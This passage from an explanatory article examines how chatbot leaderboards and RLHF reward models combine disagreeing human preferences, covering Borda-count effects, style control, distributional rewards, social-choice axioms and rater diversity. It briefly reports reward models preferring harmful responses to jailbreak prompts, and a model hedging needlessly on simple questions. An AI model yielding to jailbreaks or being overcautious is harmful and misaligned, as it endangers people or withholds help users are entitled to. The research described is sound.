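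Separate scores also leave a problem with the Bradley-Terry model itself unsolved. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examined the same dataset and found that when two models came from the same company, voters favoured the stronger one more consistently than the scores predicted. The log-odds were about 1.17 times the predicted value. When each model had a separate score for each of 20 topics, the factor rose slightly to 1.24. Prompts still vary within a topic, so a finer division might reduce the discrepancy.

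### Adjusting for style

Another response is to separate a model's style from the substance of its answers. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced this adjustment in August of that year and called it style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how it works. They added the difference in length between the two responses to the formula:

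P(model A beats model B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz), with z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total length means that 20 extra words raise z more when the responses are short. For responses of 520 and 500 words, z is 0.02, while for 40 and 20 words it is 0.33. (The actual calculation counts tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The number γ measures how much voters favour longer responses in general. If γ is positive, some of a long-winded model's wins count as an effect of length, which lowers the model's β. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect.

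Adjusting for style moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. Style may also explain part of the later result on data processing, because Jung and colleagues did not adjust their win rates for style. In LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking of the same votes also has no Claude model in the top ten.

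Style control doesn't separate padding from useful detail. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out that explaining each step can make an answer both longer and better, and the formula may then attribute some of the improvement to style. It also doesn't adjust for qualities such as confidence or flattery, which are harder to count than headings.

Using one γ for all prompts again averages over prompt types, even though a numbered list may help in a recipe and spoil a poem. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects on search questions than on ordinary chat, and made the unadjusted ranking the default for search. Arena now publishes rankings with and without the adjustment for text, search, documents and user-uploaded images. Readers can choose between the two, but publishing both doesn't settle how much style should count.

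### Rankings for one prompt or one user

A ranking can also take the prompt as an input. LMArena's Prompt-to-Leaderboard learns from past votes to predict which model people would prefer on a given prompt, according to Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies for investors. In effect, each model's β becomes a function of the prompt, so a dosage question and a comic poem can have different winners without anyone defining categories.

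Most prompts are new, however, so the system has to generalise from votes on other prompts, and it may do this badly for unusual ones. It also predicts what voters would choose, so it will repeat their mistakes on tax calculations. And people usually choose one chatbot for many tasks. Picking one for a whole office would mean combining the rankings for all the prompts its staff might write, which again requires weights.

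Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users set these weights themselves. Users select categories, exclude irrelevant subcategories and give extra weight to others, and the tool recalculates the ranking. They can also read the prompts behind each result. In the paper's example, a team making a tutoring app for teenagers excludes software development and finds two promising models. One is stronger in maths and physics, and the other is more consistent across subjects and better at languages.

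Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI tried the tool in 45-minute sessions. One, who had considered Claude Opus the best model, found that Gemini Pro did better in the categories they had selected. Another ignored a 100% win rate for Kimi in maths education because it came from too few votes. One participant mentally gave less weight to comparing decimal numbers, reasoning that students could do that without help. The sessions show that people can use such a tool to think about their priorities, but the researchers didn't test whether anyone ended up with a better model for their work.

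In the invented example, a user of this tool could choose 30/70 over 70/30 instead of inheriting the mix of prompts that Arena's visitors submit. But the researchers warn that an organisation might choose weights that focus on a narrow goal or build its own biases into the ranking. The tool also still uses win rates for every kind of prompt, so a wrong maths answer that voters liked counts as a success, whatever weight the user gives maths.

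Arena already uses other measures for some tasks. Its leaderboard for agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering, opened in June 2026 and uses signals such as how often users retry a request or download the resulting file. Jung and colleagues suggest letting users choose a measure for each category, such as the share of correct answers for maths. The tutoring team could then stop rewarding wrong answers in maths and keep using votes for essays. But to get one ranking, the team would have to decide how many extra correct maths answers make up for a lower win rate on essays.

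## What a learned score computes when raters disagree

Reward models, like Arena's ranking, combine the choices of people who want different things. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that all raters score the two responses the same way and disagree only because each sometimes picks the lower-scoring response by chance. If some raters always prefer short answers and others always prefer long ones, that assumption is false, and the fitted scores need another interpretation.

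### Taste, ambiguity and error

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual judgements behind two datasets whose publishers had released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. The paper counts a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

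These percentages alone don't show that the raters had different tastes. Four raters who shared one standard, but each misjudged 12% of pairs at random, would also split on about 40% of pairs. Better evidence comes from the responses, which the researchers read to work out why raters had disagreed. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
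|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

One ambiguous request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a type of database). One response described itself as a reliable server, and the other imitated the command line. Both interpretations of the request are reasonable, so a rater could prefer either response without being mistaken.

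Zhang and colleagues inferred these causes without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately about them (0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). Most pairs differ in length, so it is easy to attribute a disagreement to length even when the real cause was a careless rater. Some of the disagreement in preference data is surely noise. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF at 37% and cites work that attributes much of it to random error. But random error can't explain cases like the database request.

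Reward models often predict a clear winner where raters found none. On MultiPref, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model predicted an average preference of 84% for one response where raters agreed, and 76% where most raters called a tie. Another model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, put the two responses 1.57 points apart on average where raters agreed and 1.22 points apart where they disagreed.

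Developers contribute to this when they keep only the majority's choice for each pair, as they commonly do. If 60% of people prefer a response, a majority of five raters will prefer it 68% of the time, so the best-fitting score gap rises from 0.41 to 0.77. An 80/20 split becomes 94/6, and the gap doubles from 1.39 to 2.79. Training on every rater's label avoids this distortion. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it made the reward models less decisive on all kinds of pairs, but they still didn't clearly separate diverging pairs from those the raters agreed on.

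### Average win rates

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a learned score computes when raters disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. One example is the rater's identity. Another is the instruction to judge helpfulness or harmlessness, which the reward models trained on HH-RLHF did not receive.

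Their theorem says that a Bradley-Terry score fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons that a response wins:

BC(a) = average over all responses b of P(a preferred to b)

For any two responses, r(a) > r(b) if and only if BC(a) > BC(b). The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. It also assumes the loss has a minimum, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees.

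The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to any one score can't improve the fit. Without the penalty, this condition for response a is

Σ [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − P(a preferred to c)] = 0, summed over every other response c

The fitted scores therefore predict each response's average win rate exactly, even if their predictions for individual match-ups are wrong. If a has a higher score than b, the model predicts that a beats b more than half the time and does better than b against each of the other responses. So a's predicted average is higher than b's, and since predicted and actual averages are equal, its actual average is higher too.

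For example, suppose 55% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The average win rates are 0.55 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.225 for C, so B gets the highest score although most raters put A first. If we fix A's score at 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C.

| Comparison | Actual share | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
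| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The scores get all three comparisons wrong and reverse the raters' preference in the first. No other set of scores would achieve a lower Bradley-Terry loss, because with one number per response, B's unanimous wins over C also raise its score relative to A.

If the developers had never included C, A would have won with 55% of the comparisons, even though nobody's opinion of A or B would have changed. A would also come first if the developers compared A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compared either with C. A could also come first if they gave each pair to a panel of raters and kept only the majority's choice, because a panel favours A over B more often than a single rater does. About 20 raters per pair would be enough, but with five, B would still come first.

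B may be a reasonable choice, since every rater ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last. But the developers didn't choose this rule over majority rule. It follows from the loss function and from which responses they happened to compare. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) notes that Arena's ranking is also effectively a Borda count, so the order of two chatbots there can depend on which other chatbots people compare them with.

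In practice, a reward model also generalises from other prompts and can't assign an arbitrary score to every response. The theorem is best read as describing the goal of training, not what any particular reward model has learned.

### What a win rate leaves out

The Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American school students on university applications. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for students from low-income families. Say 80% of users find this information slightly annoying and lose 1 point each, while the other 20% gain 10 points each. Including the information gains 1.2 points per user on average. But a response that includes it loses 80% of comparisons with one that doesn't, so its learned score is 1.39 lower.

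The paper shows that each rater in effect contributes a response's percentile in her own ranking of all the responses. A response at the top of her ranking counts the same whether it pays for her degree or just has nicer formatting. This protects the majority from small groups with extreme preferences, which the researchers acknowledge could be an advantage, but it also gives no extra weight to the raters with the most at stake.

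The score ranks responses by their average value if raters differ from the average by random amounts that follow the same distribution for every response, so that no response is more divisive than another. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The failure comes from the data, so replacing the score with something more elaborate would not fix it. Asking people to rate how much each response is worth to them could help if their ratings were honest and comparable.

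Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the example with three responses, A's supporters could claim to prefer C to B. A would then come first, with an average win rate of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B. To do this, raters must know what the others prefer and coordinate, which paid contractors who see random pairs can hardly do. It would be easier for an organised group of users whose feedback goes into training.

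### Scores with a spread

To make hidden disagreement visible, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores. In the simpler version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the chance that a rater prefers a to b is

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents differences between raters or between their instructions. It would remain even with unlimited data, unlike the uncertainty that comes from having too few comparisons.

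They tested this on HH-RLHF without giving the model labels to separate helpfulness comparisons from harmlessness comparisons. The predicted spread accounted for a much larger share of the variation in scores when they mixed the two kinds of comparison than when they used either alone, so the model had detected the conflict between them.

The distributions also helped against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The researchers collected pairs of responses to such prompts, one safe and one harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. The researchers then scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean, which lowers the score when raters disagree. Suppose a harmful response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while a safe one has a mean of 0.5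 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful one has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is about −3.7, compared with −0.7 for the safe one. The better of two versions of this method cut the rate to 13.4% and lowered accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons by 2 points.

The test used reward models to choose between prepared responses, and the researchers trained no chatbot on the new scores. The gain came entirely from the pessimism, since ranking by the mean of the distributions did worse than the ordinary score. The pessimistic score is still one number per response, so a single number can handle this conflict better than the Borda count does if someone decides that disagreement should count against a response. That rule is sensible for instructions on cutting down a stop sign, one of the prompts in the paper. It would be a bad rule for poems, because it would penalise any poem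 that half the readers love and half dislike.

Zhang and colleagues also used every rater's judgement to train reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. These models were better than standard ones at distinguishing pairs of responses that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. They scored 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### From a small majority to near-certainty

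Training a chatbot on the score can turn a small majority into near-unanimity. Slocum and colleagues derive a simple rule for two responses from the exact solution. If a share p of raters prefer a response, the trained policy gives it with probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

When the responses start out equally likely, β = 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, which is how a 60/40 split led to a 98/2 policy in the first section. According to the paper, β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even a 51/49 split leads to a 98/2 policy. In the example with three responses, the policy with β = 0.1 produces B 99.5% of the time, although 55% of raters prefer A to B.

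The score itself is not to blame for this. A gap of 0.41 still records that the split was 60/40, and the penalty then discards the information. Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty's two functions, keeping the policy close to the starting model and keeping its responses varied. They separate them:

E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

Here H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are, and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy gives responses that the starting model would rarely give. With two responses, the policy's probability of giving each one is proportional to π_ref^(β/α) · p^(1/α). If α = 1 and the starting probabilities are equal, the policy matches the raters' 60/40 split. A lower α favours the majority more, so α = 0.5 gives 69/31.

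The method has a drawback when some responses are simply worse than others. With the scores from the three-response example and α = 1, the policy would give B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. But every rater prefers B to C, so giving C 12% of the time benefits nobody. This may be one reason the researchers got the best results with α between its usual value and 1. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, the method increased variety with less damage to quality than the usual approach of making each word choice more random, which soon produced strings that weren't words. They suggest that magnifying majorities to some extent is useful because it averages out raters' mistakes.

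### Reversing a unanimous preference

In social choice theory, the study of voting rules and other ways of combining preferences, researchers judge these methods by properties called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues tested reward learning against two of them in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). Pareto optimality requires that one response score higher than another if every rater prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores produce that ranking.

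The scores in the example with A, B and C violate majority consistency, since they produce the ranking B, A, C and the majority's ranking is A, B, C. Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality. But Ge and colleagues prove that if the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features, as in the final layer of a reward model, the usual loss functions can violate both axioms.

An example adapted from their proof shows how a score can reverse a preference that everyone shares. Suppose responses differ in detail and warmth, and that 60% of raters value both equally, while the other 40% want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. The developers fit scores to comparisons of responses D, E and F.

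| Response | Detail, warmth | Value to majority | Value to minority | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3, 1 | 4 | −3 | 0.81 |
| E | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| F | 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| F+ | 0.9, 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.24 |

Every comparison splits 60/40, so the best fit puts D, E and F at equal distances. D differs from E by one unit of detail, so that unit must be worth 0.27. E differs from F by one unit of detail and one of warmth, and since the gap is also 0.27, warmth must be worth nothing. Then a new response, F+, is slightly warmer than F and slightly less detailed. Both groups prefer it to F, but it gets a lower score. In their proof, Ge and colleagues include near-copies of this kind in the training comparisons, so the reversal can survive even when raters have compared the two responses directly. (A later paper found a wrong value in the proof but says that it is easy to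 correct.)

An unrestricted score would have ranked F+ above F, so the problem here comes from the form of the reward model, not from using one number. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain that disagreement between raters penalises large weights, so training uses the limited weight available to fit the most common comparisons and those between very different responses. The model can then misrank responses that differ only slightly, even when every rater agrees on which is better.

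A more flexible reward model can still fail. Hollender and Kraiczy construct similar failures for polynomial scores of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width with limits on their weights. They expect the same of large language models with a fixed architecture but have not proved it. The counterexamples become more contrived as the models become more flexible. The polynomial construction uses 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10, all in carefully chosen positions.

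They also found that weighted sums do satisfy Pareto optimality when the differences between compared responses all have the same length and cover every direction evenly. In the example, the data would need as many comparisons that differ in warmth as in detail, and as many that trade one for the other. Rescaling can equalise the lengths, but covering the directions evenly may require new data. Majority consistency can still fail, though the researchers doubt that it is desirable here. If 51% of raters have one set of priorities and 49% another, the axiom requires the score to follow the 51% entirely, and to reverse if two in a hundred raters switch from the majority's priorities to the minority's.

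In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) instead add a separate correction to each response's score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. A new response has no correction, so in practice only the weighted sum can be used to score it. Their method also penalises the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong. They tested it on a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four statements on a political or social topic.

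| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, weighted sum | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| New method, weighted sum only | 0.44% | 1.72% |

These figures count reversals among the same rankings used to fit the scores, so they don't show how well the method would do on new statements. They suggest that reversals of unanimous preferences are rare in ordinary data, but that a standard score reverses majority preferences fairly often.

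### Majorities that go in circles

Sometimes no ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. Suppose a third of raters rank three poems A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it occurs even though each rater's ranking is consistent. The Bradley-Terry scores for the three poems are equal, so they predict an even split on each pair, while the raters split two to one.

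Arrow's theorem (1951) generalises this difficulty. It covers rules that combine any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking. Unless such a rule always follows one person's ranking, it can't both rank A above B whenever everyone does (Pareto optimality) and make the order of A and B depend only on how people rank those two. Borda count doesn't meet the second condition, which is why removing C changed the order of A and B earlier.

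Scoring each response produces a complete and transitive ranking, so the theorem applies to every reward model that learns such scores from rankings. It means that every way of computing the scores violates at least one of the theorem's conditions, not that good scores are impossible. A chatbot also only has to produce a response, not a ranking, so it could give each of the three poems a third of the time.

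### Training without a score

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy in this way, without giving each response a score. It uses a model that takes two responses and predicts which one people would prefer. It limits how far the policy can move from the starting model, and looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy within that limit. Without the limit, the trained policy would always give A in the first example, because A beats both alternatives. In the cycle, it would give all three poems equally often.

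Gölz and colleagues compare this method with ordinary RLHF by how much average satisfaction each can lose. In their model, each user values every response between 0 and 1. A user who compares two responses follows the Bradley-Terry formula with her own values:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(k · (u(y1) − u(y2)))

The constant k sets how reliably people choose what they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any permitted policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 3 means that some population gets only a third of what was possible.

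Random choices help here because they reveal how strongly people feel. Suppose 55% of users value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the rest value A at 0 and B at 1. B is much better on average, 0.945 to 0.55. If k = 5, the first group picks A over B only 62% of the time because it hardly cares, and B wins 65% of all comparisons. If k = 50, the first group nearly always picks A, and A wins 55%. More decisive users therefore make the problem harder, and the bounds grow with k:

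| Method | Distortion without a limit on movement | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | between about k and a multiple of k² | grows at least exponentially with k |
| Nash learning | about k/2 | about k/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about k/2 | at least about k/2 |

These are approximations for large k and unlimited data. If developers pair responses that are not independent of each other, RLHF's distortion can have no upper limit, even for a fixed k.

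The last row of the table holds because two populations can produce identical comparisons even when different responses would serve them best. At k = 5, every method therefore gives some population at most about 39% of the achievable average. Changing the reward model can't prevent this, but collecting several comparisons from each user might. This limit doesn't explain the difference between RLHF and Nash learning, since both use the same comparisons and produce a single policy. That difference is the strongest formal evidence here against training on a score for each response.

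But distortion describes the worst possible population, and the paper does not show that real raters resemble it. On an ordinary population, RLHF may do as well as Nash learning or better. In the example with k = 50, Nash learning would choose A, the response with the lower average value. If C were also available and everyone preferred B to C, RLHF could well choose B. The analysis treats each prompt separately, so it ignores how well either kind of model generalises. It also measures only the average, which can be high while a minority gets nothing it wants.

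### One policy for different groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, concentrate on that minority. They prove what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. It assumes that scores are weighted sums of bounded features and that one group's preferences stand out from the others'. The distance between the weights that fit everyone and those that fit the group alone is then at least

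ε(1 − η) / 4D

where ε measures how much the group stands out, η is its share of the raters and D limits the size of the features. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so the bound is four times as large for a 20% minority as for the 80% majority. The reward that the group loses, compared with a policy trained only for it, grows at least in proportion to the square of this distance.

The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of two groups that GPT-4 simulated, and varied the groups' relative sizes. The last column below weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training population.

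| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. The paper reports that total accuracy fell from 68.6% to 56.8%, but this total weights both groups equally. For a person picked at random from the actual population, accuracy is about the same at 10:1 as at 1:1. A developer who looked only at this population average would not notice that accuracy for the minority had fallen by almost 30 points.

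As a remedy, Chakraborty and colleagues sort raters into groups by their choices, train a reward model for each group, and train one policy to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. In one experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them short. Ordinary RLHF produced long positive reviews, while the new method produced short positive ones, which suited both groups. Training on a single score that gave more weight to brevity might also have produced short positive reviews.

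One problem with this remedy is that identifying the worst-off group requires some convention for comparing scores, because separately trained reward models have their own arbitrary constants for each prompt. Another is that it gives a group of 1% as much protection as a group of 40%.

The impossibility result shows little about scores in particular, because it compares the shared policy with one made for a single group. When groups want different things, any shared policy, including the one the remedy produces, falls short of that standard for at least one group. For example, if 60% of users want response A, 40% want B, and there is no compromise between them, no shared policy can give both groups what they want every time.

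| Shared policy | Majority gets its choice | Minority gets its choice | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Each half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Developers could train any of these policies with a single score by adjusting the gap between A and B or the strength of the penalty. None of them satisfies more than 60% of users, and the fairer ones satisfy fewer. The same limit applies to Nash learning and any other method that can't tell the two kinds of user apart.

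Sometimes the chatbot can give a third response and ask the user what she wants. For the database request, it could ask whether to imitate the command line. Her reply becomes part of the next prompt, so the context is no longer hidden and a single score can favour A for her and B for someone else. But common evaluation methods can discourage such questions. Zhang and colleagues found that a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge penalised chatbots for asking for clarification, even on requests that people would interpret in different ways.

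## Whose preferences the score reflects

A score fitted to pooled choices ranks responses by their average win rate. That average depends on who the raters are, what the developers tell them to value and which responses they compare. Two companies could use the same formula and the same prompts, make no mistakes, and still produce scores that favour different people.

### Forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI chose its contractors. The researchers tested how often applicants agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, with a rough cut-off at 75% agreement. They also graded applicants' answers to sensitive prompts and asked which cultural groups' sensitive speech the applicants felt able to recognise.

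If a question has a right answer, such as whether a summary invents a fact, a test like this selects competent people. On moral or political questions, it can also filter out people who disagree with the researchers. The filter may have been weak. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without the test, whose members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the group that had passed it.

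Nineteen contractors answered a survey about themselves. The largest groups were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%). About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. They worked almost entirely in English.

The instructions given to contractors also shaped the score. Contractors were told to reward admissions of uncertainty, and the researchers suspect this is partly why the model hedged on simple questions. When a user asked what would happen if a cannonball were fired at a pumpkin, the model replied that too many factors were unpredictable, even though the pumpkin would very likely explode.

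OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts, so their interests determined what the score was trained on, much as visitors' interests do on Arena. Many of these customers came from a waiting list that started with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards the company's own networks. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so most of the data doesn't show where contractors would have disagreed. The paper says that no system can be aligned to everyone's preferences at once, and it doesn't claim that the contractors, the customers or the researchers were the right source of preferences.

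### A survey in five countries

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue that hiring a broader group of raters is not enough if the responses they compare don't differ in the ways they care about. For their study at Meta, the polling company YouGov recruited a representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with a wedding toast or with talking to one's mother, and chose among four short responses to each: the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 and three that the researchers had picked to differ in values.

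Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which put more weight on reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which prioritize economic and physical security and are associated with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values, such as autonomy, tolerance and a say in public decisions.

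For each prompt, two of the three selected responses leaned in opposite directions and the third was balanced. A secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0, and a person's position was the average of their scores. The other dimension worked the same way. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced response. On the responses from the survey, its judgements matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time.

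People's positions varied widely within every country. In English, nearly all the models' positions fell in the corner with secular-rational and self-expression values, and the paper reports that this matched only 41% of human preferences. To get this figure, the researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure therefore measures how many people's average leanings fell in the models' corner, and doesn't measure how many would like the models' answers.

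The survey gives a more favourable result on that second question. People picked the default Llama answer in 61% of their choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, where random picking would give 25%. The main analysis leaves these choices out. The default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it would often have given one side two of the four options. Leaving it out is a reasonable way to measure leanings, but it sets aside the best evidence that many people are content with what the models write. People may also have picked the default because it read more naturally than responses written to express a value.

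Leaving out the default also leaves few choices per person. If the prompts were evenly split between the two dimensions, an average American's position on each rests on about three choices. Someone who made three random choices would land at one third or lower 37% of the time, and at two thirds or higher just as often. So some of the variation between people is probably due to chance. Each model's position averages many more answers, which makes the models look more alike than the people. But chance can't explain why nearly all the models lean the same way.

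The five countries' results looked much the same, although the two dimensions separate countries clearly in the World Values Survey. The researchers suggest this is because everyday prompts are less political than the survey's questions about God or abortion. If they are right, training a separate score for each country would help little with these prompts, because most of the disagreement is between people in the same country.

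### What similar responses hide

The paper gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a chatbot to offer the comfort of their faith, and others would want a secular reply that healing takes time. Suppose the developers sample four responses from a chatbot and all four are secular. A religious rater and a secular rater might agree that the kindest one is best, even though they would disagree about a religious response if they saw one.

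A simple score shows why no learning method can recover the missing preference. Suppose a rater values a response at kindness + w × faith, where w is how much they want religious comfort. The gap between two responses is then

r(y1) − r(y2) = (difference in kindness) + w × (difference in faith)

If neither response mentions faith, the last term is zero whatever w is. A rater with w = 3 and a rater with w = −3 would then make each choice with the same probability, so the data can't distinguish them. Recruiting more raters doesn't help, and neither does predicting a distribution of scores or training without a score, because all these methods learn from the same choices. If the reward model later scores a religious response, the score depends on what the model has learned from other prompts.

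OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported that its comparisons often had no clear right answer, especially when the two responses were similar. Such pairs made up a large part of its training data. The researchers had given the labelling company about 100 of their own comparisons as examples. When responses hardly differ, raters may rely on examples like these more than on their own values.

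When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses to a prompt from one model, the set included a traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Choosing words more randomly didn't reliably help, since a model can word the same secular advice in many ways.

Rare responses are also hard to make common through training. If the religious reply starts at 1% and the secular one at 99%, scoring the religious reply 2 points higher raises it to only 7% under the exact solution with β = 1.

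### Asking for four different answers

The paper's remedy is to have one model write all four responses together and to ask that they "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. With this method, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%.

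To find out whether this helps training, the researchers took prompts from the PRISM dataset and made three sets of candidate responses. They used each set to train Llama models towards one of the four values at a time, and measured how often the trained model's answers reflected that value more than the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO:

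| Target value | One model, sampled separately | 21 models, sampled separately | One model, asked for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Asking one model for variety worked much better than sampling from 21 models. It gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 cases, which covered four training methods, two model sizes and four values. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values by putting examples in its prompt.

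GPT-4o, rather than people, chose the preferred responses in this experiment and judged the trained models. The researchers defend this by arguing that the judge was the same throughout, so only the candidate responses could explain the differences. That supports the claim about candidates, but it doesn't show that religious or security-minded people would like the trained models. Real raters also choose for many reasons at once, so their values would be harder to learn from their choices than GPT-4o's single criterion was.

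Meta used the method to collect Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. HH-RLHF has judgements from only 115 people, and most came from 28 of them. About two thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English. Meta told its raters to rely only on their own opinions, whereas OpenAI's contractors had to infer what the user wanted. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt. Raters also explained 44% of their choices.

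The raters came from a labelling company, so they are less representative than the YouGov samples, although the dataset includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The method also relies on Llama to determine what counts as a diverse set of values, and that set may leave out some that matter to people.

Better candidate responses can reveal a disagreement, but they don't settle it. If most people prefer the secular reply for the grieving user, it will still get the higher pooled score, but the developers will at least know that some people prefer a different reply.

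### Auditing reward models for opinions

Outsiders usually can't see whom a company hired or what it told them, but they can test a published reward model. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score each possible answer to questions from American opinion polls. Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if they were a population's answers, and compared them with the real answers of 60 demographic groups.

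How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. The order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Earlier research, by contrast, found that language models' own answers reflect the views of liberal, college-educated Americans.

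The method has a weakness that follows from the meaning of score gaps. Suppose two reward models both prefer "yes" to "no", one by 0.4 points and the other by 4. The conversion turns these gaps into 60% and 98% support for "yes". For a question with two answers, Elle's measure of agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two percentages:

| Score gap | Implied support for "yes" | Agreement with a group split 60/40 | Agreement with a group split 90/10 |
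|---|---|---|---|
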